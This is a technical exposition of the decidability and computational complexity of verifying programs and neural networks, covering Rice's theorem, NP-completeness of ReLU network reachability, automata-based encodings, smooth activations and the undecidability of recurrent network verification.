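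We can decide whether a one-tape machine always halts within *n* + 1 steps on inputs of length *n*. The same is true for any reasonably well-behaved limit that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*, but the question is undecidable for limits that grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*. One-tape machines that run within a limit growing more slowly than *n* log *n* accept only regular languages. Given constants *C* and *D* such that the machine never takes more than *Cn* + *D* steps, Gajser's algorithm builds an equivalent finite automaton, which is the effective translation that the automata method needs. Whether a machine runs in polynomial time is undecidable even with one tape.

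Fox proves that an undecidable behavioural property remains undecidable when finitely many exceptions are added to it. For example, "the machine computes squares, or is one of these three other machines" is not behavioural, because it depends on which machine it is as well as on what the machine computes. But an algorithm that decided this property could also be used to decide whether a machine computes squares, by first checking the machine against a list of the three exceptions.

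### Trivial properties

Non-triviality can look like a formality, but a reasonable-looking definition can fail it. Dantsin and Wolpert offer several behavioural properties that users might want of a recurrent network, including robustness when someone inserts or deletes items in the input sequence. They suggest treating a network as robust if its function is continuous. For every input *x* and every tolerance ε, there must be a δ > 0 such that, whenever another input lies within distance δ of *x* and the network halts on it, the two outputs differ by less than ε. Their distance between two sequences is the fraction of the longer one that the two do not share:

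$$d = \frac{N - L}{N}.$$

Here *N* is the length of the longer sequence, and *L* is the length of the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting items.

With this distance, every function is continuous. If *x* has length *n*, every other sequence is at least 1/(*n* + 1) away from it, so choosing δ = 1/(*n* + 1) leaves no other inputs to compare. All networks therefore have the property, and an algorithm can decide it by always answering yes.

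Dantsin and Wolpert also mention uniform continuity, which requires one δ to work for all inputs. This property is non-trivial, so Rice's theorem can apply to it. A network with a constant output is uniformly continuous, but one that outputs 0 for sequences of even length and 1 for sequences of odd length is not, because the distances get smaller as the sequences get longer.

A designer can also make a property trivial on purpose. If every program in a class sends its output through a filter that removes any deletion that comes before the first confirmation, they all follow the log rule, so nobody needs to verify each one. Other questions about the same programs may still be undecidable.

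### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. Rice added that there will be "special methods for particular functions". The deciders for five-state Turing machines are an example, and they can return UNKNOWN for a machine they cannot classify.

A sound verifier that always halts must return "unknown" on infinitely many programs for any property that Rice's theorem covers. If it returned "unknown" on only finitely many, a table could list the correct answers for those programs, and the verifier combined with the table would decide the property. Such a verifier can therefore always be improved, but no finite series of improvements will make it complete. The theorem gives no estimate of how often the verifier will return "unknown" on programs that people actually write.

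### One program and one question

A verifier may need to deal with only one program. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state Turing machine that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and halts if it finds one, so it halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is false. Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, has checked a proof that the construction is correct.

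Whether this machine halts is trivially decidable, like any single question, but that is no help to anyone who wants to know the answer.

One of Fox's proofs confuses this trivial sense of decidability with the useful one. To show that a property can be undecidable without being behavioural, Fox considers the property of having exactly *n* states and halting on every input. Fox assumes that this property is decidable for each *n*, infers that a single algorithm works for all *n*, and derives a contradiction. The inference is invalid. If the tape alphabet is fixed, there are only finitely many different *n*-state machines, so a correct table of answers exists for each *n*, but no algorithm produces the right table for every *n*. Fox's conclusion is still true, as Gajser's running-time limits show.

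### Undecidability and incompleteness

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two meanings of "undecidable". A single statement is undecidable, or more precisely "independent", relative to a set of axioms if neither it nor its negation follows from them. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern this meaning, and show that particular axiom systems leave particular statements unproved. Rice's theorem uses the other meaning, which applies to families of questions.

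The difference matters for a single machine. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does. Other researchers have proposed similar machines with 636 and 432 states, but these have not yet been verified.

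Whether the 748-state machine halts is decidable in the same trivial sense as the Goldbach question. A stronger system, ZF with the added axiom that ZF is consistent, proves that the machine never halts.

A developer who can't prove something about a program can also try rewriting it, because the proof may be possible for another program with the same behaviour. For example, if ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine computes the same function as a one-line endless loop, and it is easy to prove in ZF that the loop never halts.

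Rewriting the machine doesn't always work. Hemaspaandra and Rothe cite a result by Regan that holds for any fixed proof system whose axioms a program can list. For each such system, there is an infinite language that is computationally easy to recognise, but for every Turing machine that accepts this language, the system cannot prove that the machine accepts infinitely many strings. Switching to another machine for the same language therefore does not help, although a stronger proof system might.

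### Dantsin and Wolpert's recurrent networks

Dantsin and Wolpert prove that every non-trivial behavioural property of what they call recurrent neural network (RNN) machines is undecidable. How far this result applies to real networks depends on how they define an RNN machine.

It has an unlimited supply of registers, each of which is empty or holds a whole number of any size, and it follows a finite program. Four of its instructions come from an older model called the abacus machine:

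- halt;
- set a register to zero;
- add 1 to a register, or jump to another instruction if the register is empty;
- subtract 1 from a register, or jump if it doesn't hold a positive number.

Three further instructions work on vectors of fractions stored in the registers. One adds two vectors, another multiplies a vector by a matrix, and the third applies max(0, *x*) to each entry of a vector.

The proof shows that these machines have an acceptable numbering. RNN machines take sequences of vectors as input and output, so Dantsin and Wolpert first fix a computable one-to-one correspondence *b* between such sequences and whole numbers. If RNN machine *e* computes $\psi_e$, then

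$$\psi'_e = b \circ \psi_e \circ b^{-1}$$

is the corresponding function on numbers. It turns a number into a sequence, runs the RNN machine and turns the result back into a number.

The translation *f* works because an abacus can carry out the vector instructions using ordinary arithmetic. An abacus can therefore simulate any RNN machine, and a Turing machine can simulate the abacus. The translation *g* starts from an arbitrary abacus, which is enough because abacus machines can compute everything that Turing machines can. The matching RNN machine converts its input sequence into a number, follows the abacus's instructions, and converts the answer back into a sequence. Both translations are computable, so the general form of Rice's theorem applies.

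The proof is correct, but its second half uses nothing specific to neural networks. The theorem is about a register machine that can also do vector arithmetic. The machine's four abacus instructions are already Turing-complete, so the construction of *g* would still work without the three vector instructions. If we replaced those three with instructions for sorting lists, we could prove the same theorem about "sorting machines".

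An ordinary recurrent network has no jump instructions and no unlimited supply of registers. It has a fixed number of units and applies the same update at every step, for example

$$h_t = f(A h_{t-1} + B x_t + c),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input item, $h_t$ is the hidden state, *f* is the non-linear function, and *A*, *B* and *c* hold the weights. Dantsin and Wolpert explain that they designed their own model because they wanted one that was general enough to cover the networks people use and simple enough to analyse. An RNN machine can indeed imitate any network of this form with fractional weights and ReLU units. But undecidability for a large class doesn't carry over to the smaller classes inside it. Turing machines can imitate every finite automaton, and questions about finite automata are still decidable. Dantsin and Wolpert themselves note that their theorem leaves room for algorithms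 that work on restricted classes of networks.

Proving Rice's theorem for ordinary recurrent networks requires a new *g* that uses only the fixed update. Such constructions exist for idealised networks that store exact fractions of unlimited length and can keep running after the input ends. If the network must stop when its input ends, it always halts, and Rice's theorem does not apply in its usual form. We can then answer any question about a single input by running the network, but some questions about all inputs may still be undecidable, and each needs its own proof. If each value also has a fixed number of bits, the hidden state has finitely many possible values. A network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet is then a finite automaton, and graph search can decide whether it accepts at least one string, although the graph may be far too large for this in practice.

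## Why feedforward networks are decidable but hard to verify

Rice's theorem does not apply to feedforward networks, because they always halt and so can't simulate a program that runs forever. That alone doesn't make questions about these networks decidable, since their inputs are real numbers, which no program can try one by one.

Verifying a ReLU network is decidable because the network computes a piecewise linear function. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing on a positive number unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. When the set of active units is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so it is linear on that part of the input space. A network with *k* ReLU units has at most $2^k$ such parts, so a question about infinitely many inputs becomes a finite number of questions about linear inequalities.

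### Proving a property of the maximum network

Bollig's exact network for the larger of two numbers has three ReLU units:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output is never less than $x_1$. As in the automata method, we look for a violation, which here is an input with $N(x_1, x_2) < x_1$. Each of the three units is either active or inactive, which gives eight combinations. The second and third units can't both be active, because $x_2$ would have to be both positive and negative. That leaves six combinations.

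| Active units | Where this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 > 0$ | $(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$ |
| First and third | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 < 0$ | $(x_1 - x_2) - (-x_2) = x_1$ |
| First only | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 = 0$ | $x_1 - x_2 = x_1$ |
| Second only | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 > 0$ | $x_2$ |
| Third only | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 < 0$ | $-(-x_2) = x_2$ |
| None | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 = 0$ | $0 = x_2$ |

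A violation in the first three rows would require $x_1 < x_1$, which is impossible. A violation in the last three would require $x_2 < x_1$, but $x_1 \le x_2$ in all of those rows. So no pair of real numbers violates the property.

The same procedure finds the bug in Bollig's faulty version of the network. When its first and third units are active and its second is inactive, its output is $1.0783x_1 - 0.9511x_2 + 0.07$. With $x_2 = 0$, this exceeds $x_1$ by more than 1 when $x_1$ is greater than about 11.88. The input (12, 0) is therefore a counterexample, with an output of about 13.01.

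### Linear real arithmetic

Bollig turns this case analysis into a general method by translating networks into linear real arithmetic. This is a logic whose variables stand for real numbers. Its formulas can add variables, multiply them by fixed fractions, compare the results, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for some *x*" and "for all *x*". A ReLU unit with inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and output $y$ becomes

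$$z = b + \sum_j a_j x_j \;\wedge\; \big( (z \le 0 \wedge y = 0) \vee (z > 0 \wedge y = z) \big).$$

Joining the formulas for all the units with "and" gives a formula for the whole network whose length grows only polynomially with the network's size. An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of linear real arithmetic is true, so it can decide whether a ReLU network meets any given specification written in this logic.

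Real-valued variables help make the problem decidable. As Bollig recalls, Alfred Tarski showed that real arithmetic remains decidable even when formulas can multiply variables together, whereas Gödel's work implies that the corresponding theory of whole numbers is undecidable. However, a proof obtained this way assumes exact arithmetic, while a quantised network rounds every value to a few bits and so computes a slightly different function.

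### Why reachability is NP-complete

Checking all $2^k$ combinations is infeasible for a network with thousands of units. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, and claimed that reachability for these networks is NP-complete. In this version of the problem, the specification consists of two lists of linear inequalities, one on the input and one on the output, and the task is to decide whether some input satisfies the first while its output satisfies the second.

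The claim is true, but both halves of the original proof had errors. Sälzer and Lange corrected them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and gave a fuller account in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The first half of the proof must show that every yes-instance has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input itself, but an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not explain why a suitable one should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active units as the certificate. Given that list, the check reduces to whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which linear programming can decide in polynomial time. If the inequalities have a solution, they also have one made of short fractions, so the input works as a certificate too.

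This argument also shows that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however many inputs and purely linear units the network has. With 20 ReLU units, for example, about a million linear programs are enough.

Sälzer and Lange compare their method with another encoding, mixed-integer linear programming, which adds a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1 for each ReLU unit. If the unit receives the number $p$ and outputs $y$, the conditions are

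$$p = y - s, \qquad y, s \ge 0, \qquad y \le M(1 - z), \qquad s \le Mz.$$

Setting $z = 0$ makes the unit active and $z = 1$ makes it inactive. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the absolute value of $p$ for every allowed input. In general, such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input. Bound-propagation tools can compute one.

### The reduction from satisfiability

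The other half of the proof has to show that reachability is NP-hard. It starts from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas such as

$$(X_1 \vee X_2 \vee \neg X_3) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee X_3 \vee X_4) \wedge (\neg X_2 \vee \neg X_3 \vee \neg X_4),$$

in which each bracket, or clause, joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and uses $1 - x$ for "not". If the three items in a clause have the values *a*, *b* and *c*, the network computes

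$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network then adds up the results. In this example the sum is 3 if and only if all three clauses are true, as they are at the input (0, 1, 0, 1).

Allowing the inputs to be any real numbers causes a problem. If every input is 1/2, so is every negated input, and the three values in each clause add up to 3/2. Every clause then counts as true, so every formula would look satisfiable. Linear inequalities on the inputs can't rule this out, because if they allow 0 and 1 they also allow everything in between.

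Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ for a small constant ε. They claimed that, for *x* between 0 and 1, its value lies between 0 and ε only if *x* is within ε of 0 or 1. But the value at 1/2 is 0, and Sälzer and Lange point out that every *x* between 0 and 1 passes this test. They use

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

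instead, which is 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Requiring this value to be 0 for every input completes the reduction. Katz and colleagues fixed this half of the proof themselves in a later version, but not the half about certificates.

### Hardness for very small networks

One might hope that reachability becomes easy for networks with a simple structure. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are already enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with *n* variables, they restrict each input to the range from 0 to 1 and compute

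$$y = \sum_i \left| x_i - \tfrac12 \right| - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_j - b_j - c_j),$$

where two ReLU units produce each absolute value and the second sum has one term per clause. The output reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Simple weights don't help much either. The problem remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, namely zero, any one positive fraction and any one negative fraction.

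That single layer is very wide. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in the preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* that reachability is also NP-complete for networks with only four inputs and many layers of at most four units each.

Four inputs are too few to give each variable its own input, so a single number has to encode a string of bits. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between valid codes, so a ReLU network can read the first bit even though its output must change continuously.

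Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and preprocessing can't fix this, because any continuous function that maps every point of a solid region to a valid code must be constant. The network therefore checks each digit as it reads it. One of its four values is a flag that becomes positive at the first invalid digit and never returns to zero. The output specification requires the flag to be zero.

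Networks of width 1 can be checked in polynomial time, but whether the same is true for width 2 is an open problem. The number of layers also matters, because reachability becomes undecidable if a width-4 network can run on its own output any number of times.

Finding a violation is NP-complete, so verifying that none exists is coNP-complete. A faulty network always has a short counterexample, but a correct network may have no comparably short proof of correctness. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system with efficiently checkable proofs has short proofs for every correct network.

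### A network as a Büchi automaton

The automata method also applies to ReLU networks directly. Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, write each real number as an infinite string with a sign, binary digits and a point. To represent an input and its output together, they stack the strings so that the points line up. For the maximum network, the input (1.5, 0.5) with output 1.5 looks like this:

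```
x1:  + 1 . 1 0 0 0 ...
x2:  + 0 . 1 0 0 0 ...
y:   + 1 . 1 0 0 0 ...
```

A Büchi automaton reads the stack one column at a time and accepts it if and only if the bottom row is the network's output on the rows above.

Sälzer and colleagues build this automaton from smaller ones for addition, multiplication by a constant, and ReLU. The addition automaton reads from the left because the strings have no right-hand end. It therefore has to guess whether a carry will arrive from the next column, and it checks the guess when it gets there. The automata must also recognise different strings for the same number, such as 110.1000… and 110.0111…, both of which equal 6.5. Intersecting the small automata makes all the calculations hold at once, and deleting the rows for intermediate values leaves only the inputs and outputs.

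The result is a weak Büchi automaton, in which any group of states that can all reach one another is either entirely accepting or entirely non-accepting. In the ones that Sälzer and colleagues construct, a run that enters an accepting state stays in accepting states. This class is closed under union and intersection but not under complement. To check local robustness, Sälzer and colleagues therefore directly build an automaton for violations, which accepts outputs where some other label scores at least as high as the correct one. They intersect it with the network's automaton and one for the allowed inputs, and the network is robust if and only if the resulting automaton accepts nothing.

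The emptiness test takes time linear in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the weights. If the automaton could always be built in polynomial time, the emptiness test would solve reachability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP. Sälzer and colleagues call their approach "conceptual rather than practical".

Bollig uses the same constructions to prove that linear real arithmetic is decidable. The proof handles "for some *x*" by deleting a row and "not" by complementing the automaton. Each alternation of these steps could make the automaton exponentially larger, but Bollig cites Klaedtke's proof that the smallest deterministic weak automaton for a formula is at most doubly exponential in size.

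### Properties that compare several runs

A bank might require that raising an applicant's income never lowers their credit score, which is a condition on pairs of inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, reduce such requirements to questions about a single run of a larger network. One small helper network generates the inputs to compare, a copy of the original network processes each input, and a second helper outputs a number that is at least zero if and only if the results are acceptable. The helpers for their examples need little more than maxima, minima and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

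For the credit score, the first helper produces two applicants who differ only in income and uses a minimum and a maximum to put them in order. The second helper subtracts one score from the other. Boetius and Leue's formula for this kind of property, called monotonicity, leaves out the condition that the two inputs agree on everything else. Two applicants with equal incomes would then need equal scores, since each income is at least as high as the other. The score could therefore depend only on income, and a verifier given this formula would reject most sensible networks.

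Global robustness is also easy to define incorrectly. If any two inputs within a small distance of each other must receive the same label, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can pass, because a chain of small steps connects any two images. Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives. One limits how much the network's scores can change between nearby inputs. The other adds a label for inputs where the network is not robust and exempts any input that receives this label.

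Equivalence of two ReLU networks is decidable in the same way, although equivalence of two context-free grammars is undecidable. Checking equivalence can take much more computation than checking a single network, because it involves the ReLU units of both. Two networks with 50 ReLU units each have up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active units, compared with $2^{50}$ for one.

Some properties are decidable even though the NP and coNP results do not cover them. One example is whether a network can produce every possible output, which requires that for every output *y* there is some input *x* that produces it. Linear real arithmetic can express this property, but because it combines "for all" and "for some", checking it is generally harder than searching for a single counterexample.

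### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Many networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z)$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Softmax turns a list of scores $x_i$ into probabilities by dividing each $e^{x_i}$ by the sum of these exponentials.

Sometimes a verifier can ignore the exponentials. If softmax appears only in the last layer and the specification only concerns which label wins, Sälzer and colleagues remove it, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. But exponentials in the hidden layers remain. The condition $y = \sigma(z)$ becomes

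$$y\,(1 + e^z) = e^z,$$

which takes us from linear arithmetic to real arithmetic with multiplication and exponentials. Whether this arithmetic is decidable is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, and it is still open.

Bollig presents a proof that this problem is equivalent to verifying a certain class of networks. They can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a unit that computes $\ln(1 + \max(0, x))$. One direction is the translation above. The other recovers the logarithm from the units, using the fact that for *r* between 0 and 1

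$$\sigma^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \ln(1 + r) = \ln r.$$

Logarithms also give us exponentials, their inverses, and multiplication, since $rs = e^{\ln r + \ln s}$ for positive numbers. An algorithm that could verify every specification of these networks would therefore settle Tarski's problem. The equivalence needs specifications that can mix "for all" and "for some" freely, so it doesn't show that a simple reachability question about a sigmoid network is equally hard.

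Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this unproved conjecture in number theory rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. It matters because a computer can calculate $e^z$ to any number of digits, but no finite number of matching digits proves that two quantities are exactly equal.

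When a network's inputs lie in a bounded range, verification may fail to finish only in borderline cases. If some output lies well inside the unsafe region, a search through rational inputs will eventually find a violation. If all outputs stay some distance away from the region, checking a fine enough grid of inputs with error bounds will prove the network safe. If the outputs touch the edge of the region without entering it, both searches may run forever.

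### Verification with a tolerance

The borderline cases disappear if the verifier has some freedom in how to answer them. Bournez and colleagues fix a tolerance δ and define two cases:

- The answer must be yes if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the unsafe region.
- The answer must be no if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away from it.

Either answer is acceptable for networks in between. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem, because the algorithm has to be right only on instances promised to belong to one of the two cases.

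To show that this problem is in NP, Bournez and colleagues use an input as the certificate and calculate the network's output on it with an error of at most δ/4. They accept the certificate if the calculated output is within 3δ/2 of the unsafe region. In the yes-case, some input gives a calculated distance of at most 5δ/4, and in the no-case, every input gives one of more than 7δ/4, so the rounding error never changes the answer.

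A developer can use an algorithm for this problem as a sound verifier. If it returns no, every output is more than δ from the unsafe region, even in an in-between case. If it returns yes, some output comes within 2δ of the region, so the yes may be a false alarm.

Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6. Their theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth units, including GELU and Swish, but not softmax. They prove hardness by imitating a width-4 ReLU network with smooth units, using four units to carry its four values from layer to layer and two more to approximate each ReLU operation. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) also reports an earlier NP-completeness result for calculating a network's largest and smallest outputs to within a given error.

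So a tolerance makes the problem decidable for these smooth networks, but even with a tolerance the worst case is still hard, both for them and for ReLU networks. We can see this from Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer, whose output reaches $n/2$ if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula isn't satisfiable, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 must leave some clause false, so all three of its items round to 0. Let *t* be the sum of their values before rounding. The first sum in the network's formula is then at least *t* below its maximum of $n/2$, and the clause subtracts at least another $1 - t$ if *t* is less than 1. The output is therefore at most $n/2 - 1$, so an algorithm that calculated the network's largest output with an error below 1/2 would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

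## Recurrent networks and the start of undecidability

A feedforward ReLU network that runs on its own output 300 times is equivalent to a single feedforward network made of 300 copies, so questions about it in linear real arithmetic remain decidable. This equivalence no longer holds when the number of repetitions has no limit. If the values can also have any number of digits, a ReLU network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine.

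### Storing a tape in one number

A network with a fixed number of units holds a fixed number of values, but a Turing machine may use any amount of tape. A single value therefore has to hold a whole string of tape symbols. The base-4 code from the narrow feedforward networks, which writes a 0 bit as the digit 1 and a 1 bit as the digit 3, can do this. Bournez and colleagues trace it to Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who published it in 1991. The code for a string of bits $u_1 u_2 \ldots u_n$ is the number

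$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2u_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

The string 101 is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375, and the empty string is 0.

The number works as a stack with the first bit on top, and ReLU units can carry out the three operations a stack needs.

- **Read.** The first digit of a non-empty string is $d(x) = 1 + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)$. For 0.859375 this gives 1 + 2.875 − 0.875 = 3, so the first bit is 1.
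- **Pop.** The string without its first bit has the code $4x - d(x)$. Here that is 3.4375 − 3 = 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for 01.
- **Push.** Adding a bit *b* on top gives $(x + 2b + 1)/4$. Pushing 1 back onto 0.4375 gives 3.4375/4 = 0.859375 again.

Ordinary binary fractions would not work. An infinite tape that reads 0111… would have the same code as one that reads 1000…, because both fractions equal 1/2. Codes for finite strings can also be too close together. The code for a 0 followed by *n* − 1 ones is only $2^{-n}$ below 1/2, while the codes for strings that begin with 1 start at 1/2. To tell these apart, the read operation would need a slope of at least $2^n$, but a network with fixed weights has a maximum slope.

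In the base-4 code, strings that begin with 0 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and strings that begin with 1 lie between 3/4 and 1. A slope of 8 is enough to separate the two groups, however long the strings are.

### From two stacks to a Turing machine

Two stacks can represent a tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head and the other holds the rest, with the symbols nearest the head on top. To move the head one cell to the right, the network pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it onto the left one.

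The network also has to choose the right operation for the machine's current state and symbol, and it has no jump instructions like those in Dantsin and Wolpert's RNN machines. It can make the choice with a switch. If *s* is 0 or 1 and *v* lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v + s - 1)$$

equals *v* when *s* = 1 and 0 when *s* = 0. The network can therefore compute the result of every possible operation, switch off all but the correct one, and add up what is left. Repeating this update runs the machine step by step.

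Bournez and colleagues describe a version whose layers are only three units wide. One unit holds the left part of the tape, another holds the right part, preceded by a few digits for the machine's state, and the third is working space.

An algorithm that could tell whether such a network ever reaches a given set of values would solve the halting problem, because those values could be the ones that represent the machine's halted state. This is true even if the network has only one allowed starting point.

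The halting problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network when only its starting point varies. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program written on their tape. A network that imitates a universal machine has a starting point for each of the infinitely many programs, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether that network eventually reaches its halted state.

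This construction needs exact arithmetic. Each push adds two binary digits to a value, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 tape symbols. Each pop multiplies any existing rounding error by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten pops. With a fixed number of bits per value, the network has only finitely many states and can't imitate every Turing machine.

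### Networks that stop when their input ends

The networks above receive their data at the start and can then run for any number of steps. A recurrent spam filter always halts, because it stops at the end of the message, but Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given network of this kind accepts at least one string.

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced. When such an automaton reads a letter, it moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. A string's acceptance probability is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

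Even a two-state automaton can record its whole input in this probability. The probability *p* of being in the accepting state starts at 0. Reading 0 changes *p* to *p*/2, and reading 1 changes it to (1 + *p*)/2. On the input 110, *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which is the input written backwards after the point.

Bollig uses this to encode Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable problem about tiles. Each tile has one bit string on top and another on the bottom, and we have an unlimited supply of each kind. The question is whether some row of tiles spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. Suppose there are two kinds of tile:

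| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 11 |
| b | 110 | 10 |

The row "ab" is a solution because its top and bottom both spell 1110. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists.

Each kind of tile becomes a letter. One automaton reads a row of tiles and processes the top strings as above, so its acceptance probability *p* encodes the whole top string. A second automaton does the same for the bottom strings, with acceptance probability *q*. Bollig first rewrites the tiles so that every string begins with 1, because otherwise different strings such as 1 and 01 would have the same code. Then *p* = *q* if and only if the row is a solution.

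A third automaton combines them. It chooses one of the two at random with equal probability, and reverses the answer if it chose the one for the bottom. Its acceptance probability is

$$r = \tfrac12\big(p + (1 - q)\big),$$

which is exactly 1/2 if and only if *p* = *q*. For the row "ab", both *p* and *q* are 0.4375, so *r* = 1/2. For "a" alone, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.75, so *r* = 0.375.

A classifier usually accepts everything at or above a threshold, so the proof needs one more step. Bollig builds an automaton with acceptance probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when *r* = 1/2. Some string therefore has an acceptance probability of at least 1/4 if and only if the tiles have a solution.

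The remaining step is to simulate the automaton with a recurrent network. The network's hidden state can store the probability of being in each of the automaton's states. Updating these probabilities is harder, because the automaton has a different table of transition probabilities for each letter, while the network applies the same weights to its hidden state at every step.

Bollig gets round this by making a copy of each state for each letter, which the automaton can enter only by reading that letter. No two tables then have non-zero entries in the same position, so the network can use their sum as its weights. At each step, the network subtracts 1 from the value of every copy that belongs to a letter other than the one just read. Those values were at most 1, so ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct new probabilities. The output layer compares the total probability of the accepting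 states with the threshold.

An algorithm that could decide emptiness for recurrent networks would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem. Emptiness is a very simple specification. If a network accepts exactly the strings that violate some rule, emptiness means that no string breaks the rule. An exhaustive search will eventually confirm that a network accepts something if it does, so if emptiness were semidecidable, it would also be decidable. Emptiness is therefore not semidecidable, and every sound verifier must fail to certify some network that accepts nothing.

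Decidability here also depends on the range of values in the hidden state. The same problem is decidable for networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, which Bollig sets as an exercise. With *n* such units there are at most $2^n$ hidden states, so the network is a finite automaton.

### How the time limit changes the cost

Verification can also be limited to at most *T* repetitions of a network, a case between a single pass and unlimited repetition. In a preprint, Bournez and colleagues study this case for ReLU networks that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers in the same range, with no layer more than four units wide. Given a network, a set of allowed starting points, a set of targets and the limit *T*, the problem is to decide whether some allowed starting point leads to a target within *T* repetitions.

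The cost depends on how the instance writes *T*. In unary notation, a limit of 1,000,000 takes a million marks, so the number of repetitions can never exceed the length of the instance. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits, and every extra digit doubles it. Bournez and colleagues prove three results:

- With *T* in unary, the problem is NP-complete.
- With *T* in binary, it is NEXP-complete.
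- With no limit, it is undecidable.

The encoding of the tape helps to explain the first two. A starting point can contain any string of bits, so asking whether a suitable one exists is like asking whether a suitable certificate exists. The simulated Turing machine reads the certificate from its tape and checks it, and in *T* steps it can read at most *T* bits. The certificate is therefore at most as long as the instance if *T* is written in unary, as in NP, but can be exponentially longer if *T* is written in binary, as in NEXP.

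Because NEXP is strictly larger than NP, the problem with *T* in binary has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

With no limit, the problem is still semidecidable, since a program can try *T* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Allowing some error in the answer doesn't make the problem decidable. A network can output 0 until the simulated machine halts and 1 from then on, so calculating its largest output over all time with an error below 1/4 would determine whether the machine ever halts.

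Keeping the network narrow doesn't help either, since all three results hold at width 4, where even a single pass is NP-complete to check.

### Starting points that encode no tape

Verifiers normally check every point in a box, but almost no point in a box is a valid code. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is valid (1 or 3) make up half of the interval from 0 to 1, and those whose first *n* digits are all valid make up $2^{-n}$ of it. The numbers with only valid digits therefore have total length zero.

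This could make a reduction give the wrong answer, because the simulated machine might run forever on every tape while some meaningless starting point still leads the network to its target. Bournez and colleagues prevent this with the same flag as in the single-pass case, a fourth value that must be 0 at the target.

Before the simulation uses the first digit of a value *x*, the network computes

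$$e(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 4x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - |4x - \tfrac52|\big).$$

This is 0 when the digit is valid and positive when it isn't. The network then replaces the flag *f* with the larger of *f* and *e*(*x*), which ReLU units can compute as *f* + ReLU(*e*(*x*) − *f*).

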